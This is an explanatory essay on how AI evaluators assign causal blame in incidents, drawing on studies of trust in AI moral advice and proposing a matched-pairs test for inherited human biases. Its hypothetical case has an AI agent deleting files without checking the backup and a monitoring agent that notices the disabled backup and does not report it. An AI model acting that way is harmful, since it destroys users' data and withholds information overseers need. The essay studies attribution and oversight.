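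Separate headings don't guarantee independent judgments either. A language model that has just identified a policy breach might overstate how much the loss depended on it. Developers could test for this by adding an irrelevant breach to an incident and checking whether the answer about dependence changes. Readers who see that the technician broke the policy may also pay less attention to the agent, even when the agent's contribution is in the row above. Researchers could compare what investigators fix after reading a report with separate headings, a plain but-for report, and a single set of scores.

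The compromise is hardest to maintain in training, where the usual methods need a single grade. A developer then has to decide how much to deduct for a harmful outcome and how much for a broken rule, and so must again decide how much norms should count. One option is to grade the agent on what it could have known and done before the outcome. The agent would then lose marks for failing to check the backup, whether or not a technician had switched it off that night.

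## What would disagreement between people and AI evaluators mean for trust and oversight?

Suppose the evaluator reports that the data loss depended on the agent's clean-up as well as on the technician's breach, but a manager who reads the report thinks the technician alone caused the loss. The manager's next step should depend on what the manager and the evaluator disagree about.

The manager and the evaluator may disagree about what would have happened without the clean-up. The manager might believe that another program was due to delete the same files an hour later, so skipping the clean-up would not have saved them. Evidence can settle this, so the manager should check the schedule, or restore a copy of the system and run the night again without the clean-up, before deferring to the evaluator or overruling it.

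They may instead disagree over which alternative is relevant. The evaluator compares the clean-up with no clean-up. The manager, who thinks of the clean-up as something that happens every night, considers only whether the technician could have left the backup on. More evidence about what happened that night won't resolve this disagreement. The manager should write down both alternatives and ask the evaluator for the result under each. If the aim is to prevent another loss, only the alternatives the company could bring about matter.

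They may also agree on all of this but disagree about how norms should count. The manager accepts that the files would have survived without the clean-up, but still says the technician caused the loss because the technician broke the policy. Someone with authority over the company's standards has to decide whether breaking the policy should count in this way, and should record the decision so that later incidents are treated the same. If the manager keeps correcting the evaluator's scores until they look right, the manager is making that decision without noticing.

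### Do people trust an AI system that disagrees with them?

Most experiments on this question concern moral advice, so they apply to causal verdicts only by analogy. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding with it. They gave their own answer, read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI adviser, and rated how trustworthy the adviser was. The human and AI recommendations used the same arguments, but people trusted the AI less and blamed others more for following its advice.

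People trusted both kinds of adviser more when they agreed with the advice, but they still trusted the AI less than the human. Even those who agreed with the AI expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human. An AI evaluator that matched people's verdicts perfectly might therefore still earn less trust than a person who gave the same verdicts.

The 1,030 participants in the second study expected the AI to favour the greater good, and they trusted advisers less when the advice surprised them. Reviewers might similarly be more tolerant of an unexpected causal verdict if they knew beforehand that the evaluator used a but-for test, though the study didn't examine this.

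People can be swayed by advice from an AI they distrust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice. In a study from Wolff's dissertation, participants made a moral decision, read advice and decided again. They were much less likely to keep their first choice if the advice opposed it, and AI and human advice had comparable effects. Reviewers who record a verdict before seeing the AI evaluator's may therefore still defer to it, but the record would show when they changed their verdict.

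### Do explanations help?

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people respond to an AI's reasons or just to its recommendation. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. The researchers used a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

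In the second of their three experiments, 490 people first asked an AI for advice on other problems. For half of them it gave absurd answers, such as recommending interpretive dance to people whose teammates weren't doing their share. These participants rated its quality at −33.4 on average, compared with 38.0 in the other half. Yet when both groups then read the same sensible-sounding advice about the dilemma, it changed their judgments by similar amounts. The first group's average rating rose to 0.6, so later advice can partly restore people's opinion of an AI.

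The third experiment, with 663 participants, varied the reasons given for the selfish option. A recommendation that gave no reasons and only restated the dilemma moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive. Patently bad reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found no significant difference between advice with reasons and advice without them.

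People rated the AI as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons. So a company that measured only trust could conclude that explanations helped reviewers judge verdicts, when they might have accepted the same verdicts without any explanation.

People may not notice that they are deferring. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral authority. None mentioned following the advice blindly, and those who went along with it gave their own reasons. Reviewers might give similarly reassuring answers in interviews even if they were deferring to an AI evaluator.

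The experiments in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* come closest to testing a verdict on blame. Participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague, a case that most people are reluctant to call good or bad, and then saw a manager's verdict. Their acceptance of the verdict did not differ significantly between human and AI managers. A second experiment showed two opposing verdicts together and found no general preference for either kind of judge. People preferred the AI's verdict only when it approved of the refusal and the human condemned it.

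### Does the kind of disagreement matter?

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026) separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers discussing eight everyday dilemmas. For example, someone who puts family first might be offered a promotion that would leave less time with the children. One adviser says to decline because being present matters, another says to decline because a bigger offer may come later, and the third says to accept because the money will support the family.

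Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40 percent of choices). That adviser and the participant disagree about how best to serve a shared value, which is closer to a disagreement about facts than to one about norms. Reviewers may therefore find a factual disagreement with an evaluator easier to accept than one about norms. However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" one.

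The preference also weakened when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks. Twelve percent of participants wanted no adviser at all for consultation, compared with 38 percent for letting the AI act on their behalf. A company shouldn't assume that reviewers who like consulting an evaluator would let it discipline staff or shut down an agent by itself.

People may also accept some parts of an evaluator's report more readily than others. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking compliance with moral standards and 34.5 for making moral decisions. This suggests that the manager would more readily accept the evaluator's finding that the technician broke the policy than its opinion of what the technician deserves.

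### How human patterns could enter an evaluator

Developers could train an evaluator by collecting people's ratings of how far each act caused an incident and adjusting the model until it predicts them. Each rating can be thought of as a sum:

rating = dependence on the act + effect of norms + the rater's own error

A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average rating for each type of case. Averaging over enough raters cancels out their individual errors but not the effect of norms, because most raters share it. Collecting more ratings therefore only makes the model reproduce that effect more precisely.

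Training on choices between two reports could have the same result. Kirfel and colleagues found that when an outcome needed both a normal and an abnormal event, most people chose the explanation that named the abnormal one. A model rewarded for winning such comparisons would therefore learn to name the technician and leave out the clean-up. Models can also pick up human patterns of judgment from their training text before anyone rates them, but measured gaps between models and people show that they don't do this reliably.

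The usual tests might not reveal that an AI evaluator has inherited a human blind spot. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. A shared blind spot would help an evaluator do well on such a test, because the evaluator would make the same mistakes as people.

### Three possible blind spots

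The first blind spot is harm done by permitted or routine actions, such as the clean-up, which people tend to overlook when someone else has broken a rule. The blind spot may be reversed in disjunctive cases, where either action alone would be enough to cause the harm. If a routine job and an unauthorised one each use enough memory to crash a server, an evaluator that copied people could understate how much the unauthorised job contributed to the crash.

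Harm by omission is another. Suppose a monitoring agent detected that the backup was off and didn't report it, and no policy required it to. People tend to see omissions as less causal than actions, and this omission broke no norm, so an evaluator trained on their ratings might overlook it for both reasons. Lee and colleagues measured a preference for inaction in several language models, but they didn't establish that it came from human ratings.

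Many components can also contribute to one harm. *Who is to blame when spreading behavior cascades into harm* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,777 people in which participants blamed the person who started a chain of actions for the harm at its end, tracing the origin to the second degree of separation. An evaluator that did the same could focus on whoever started a long process and overlook the later components that let an error through.

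A but-for evaluator has trouble here too. If ten agents each send a server 100 requests a minute, and the server crashes at anything above 750, removing any one agent still leaves 900 requests, so the evaluator counts none of them as a cause. It has to remove agents in groups to find that removing any three would have prevented the crash.

| Harm from | Evidence in people | Evidence in AI evaluators |
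|---|---|---|
| Permitted or routine actions | Shown for conjunctive cases | Inferred |
| Omissions | Shown | Shown in some language models, but not traced to human ratings |
| Many components | Partly shown, for chains of human actions | Inferred |

Developers could test the inferences by training one copy of a model on people's causal ratings and another on the results of rerunning each incident without the act in question. They could then compare what the two copies miss.

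### When a stricter evaluator seems wrong

Correcting these patterns risks putting reviewers off. An evaluator that says the clean-up was as much a cause as the breach may be right by the but-for test but seem obtuse to reviewers. They may stop reading if it also lists the employee who saved the files in that folder. The absurd reasons about sentient laptops pushed people away from the advice, and a correct causal verdict that looks absurd might do the same. This is an inference, since none of the experiments on advice compared causal verdicts based on different standards.

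Juries raise a further difficulty, because how they act on a verdict about an AI system depends on who can be liable. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, one of which also involved an AI system that deleted business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system can't bear legal fault.

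About 36 percent of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror first assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, those shares became 25 percent for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on part of its share. In 26 of the 95 verdicts that the researchers could compare, the shift went beyond a proportional increase in everyone's share.

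A report that accurately names the agent's clean-up as a cause could therefore end up costing the victim money. It would help to state who gave the agent permission to delete files without a check. Two proposed laws might also change who pays, though neither would determine what counts as a cause. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* in Transformer, the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in the US Congress in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

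### A test with matched pairs

Developers can look for both problems by giving people and the evaluator pairs of cases that differ in one detail. The data loss could supply these pairs:

| What differs | The two versions | Should the answer about dependence change? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant norm | Company policy forbids or allows switching off the backup | No |
| Irrelevant norm | The technician wears the wrong badge or the right one | No |
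| Structure | The loss needs both acts, or either is enough | Yes |
| Type of agent | An AI system or an employee deletes the files | No |

Each person should read only one version, because seeing both can change the answer. The AI evaluator should get each version several times, in a new conversation each time. People and the evaluator should answer the same questions: whether the files would have survived without the act, what the person or system could have done instead, and to what extent the act caused the loss.

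The developers then compare the changes in the causal ratings:

gap = change in the evaluator's rating − change in people's rating

Suppose people's average rating of the clean-up falls from 60 to 35 when the technician breaks a policy, while the evaluator's stays at 80. The changes differ by 25 points. Comparing changes is better than comparing the ratings themselves, because the evaluator may give higher ratings in general.

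To classify the gap, developers should first compare people's and the AI evaluator's answers about whether the files would have survived. If the answers differ, they disagree about the facts. If the answers match, new groups should rate the same versions with the alternative stated, for example "compared with a night on which the agent did not run". If the gap then disappears, it came from the choice of alternative, but if it remains, that suggests a disagreement over how norms should count. More than one kind of disagreement may be present, so each step may shrink the gap without closing it.

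People's explanations of their ratings could mislead, although asking for them would be simpler. Nguyen and colleagues also told their jurors how the division of fault would affect compensation. Few jurors moved their verdicts across a legal threshold in response, and those who did tended to cite a new argument or factual assumption instead of the legal rule. A disagreement over norms could similarly look like one over facts.

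The test needs many participants, because detecting small differences between norm effects can take more than a thousand people. Its last step also depends on why norms matter, which is still disputed. If norms affect people's ratings by directing attention to certain alternatives, stating the alternative should remove most of the effect. If people are instead exaggerating the contribution of someone they want to blame, much of the effect should remain.
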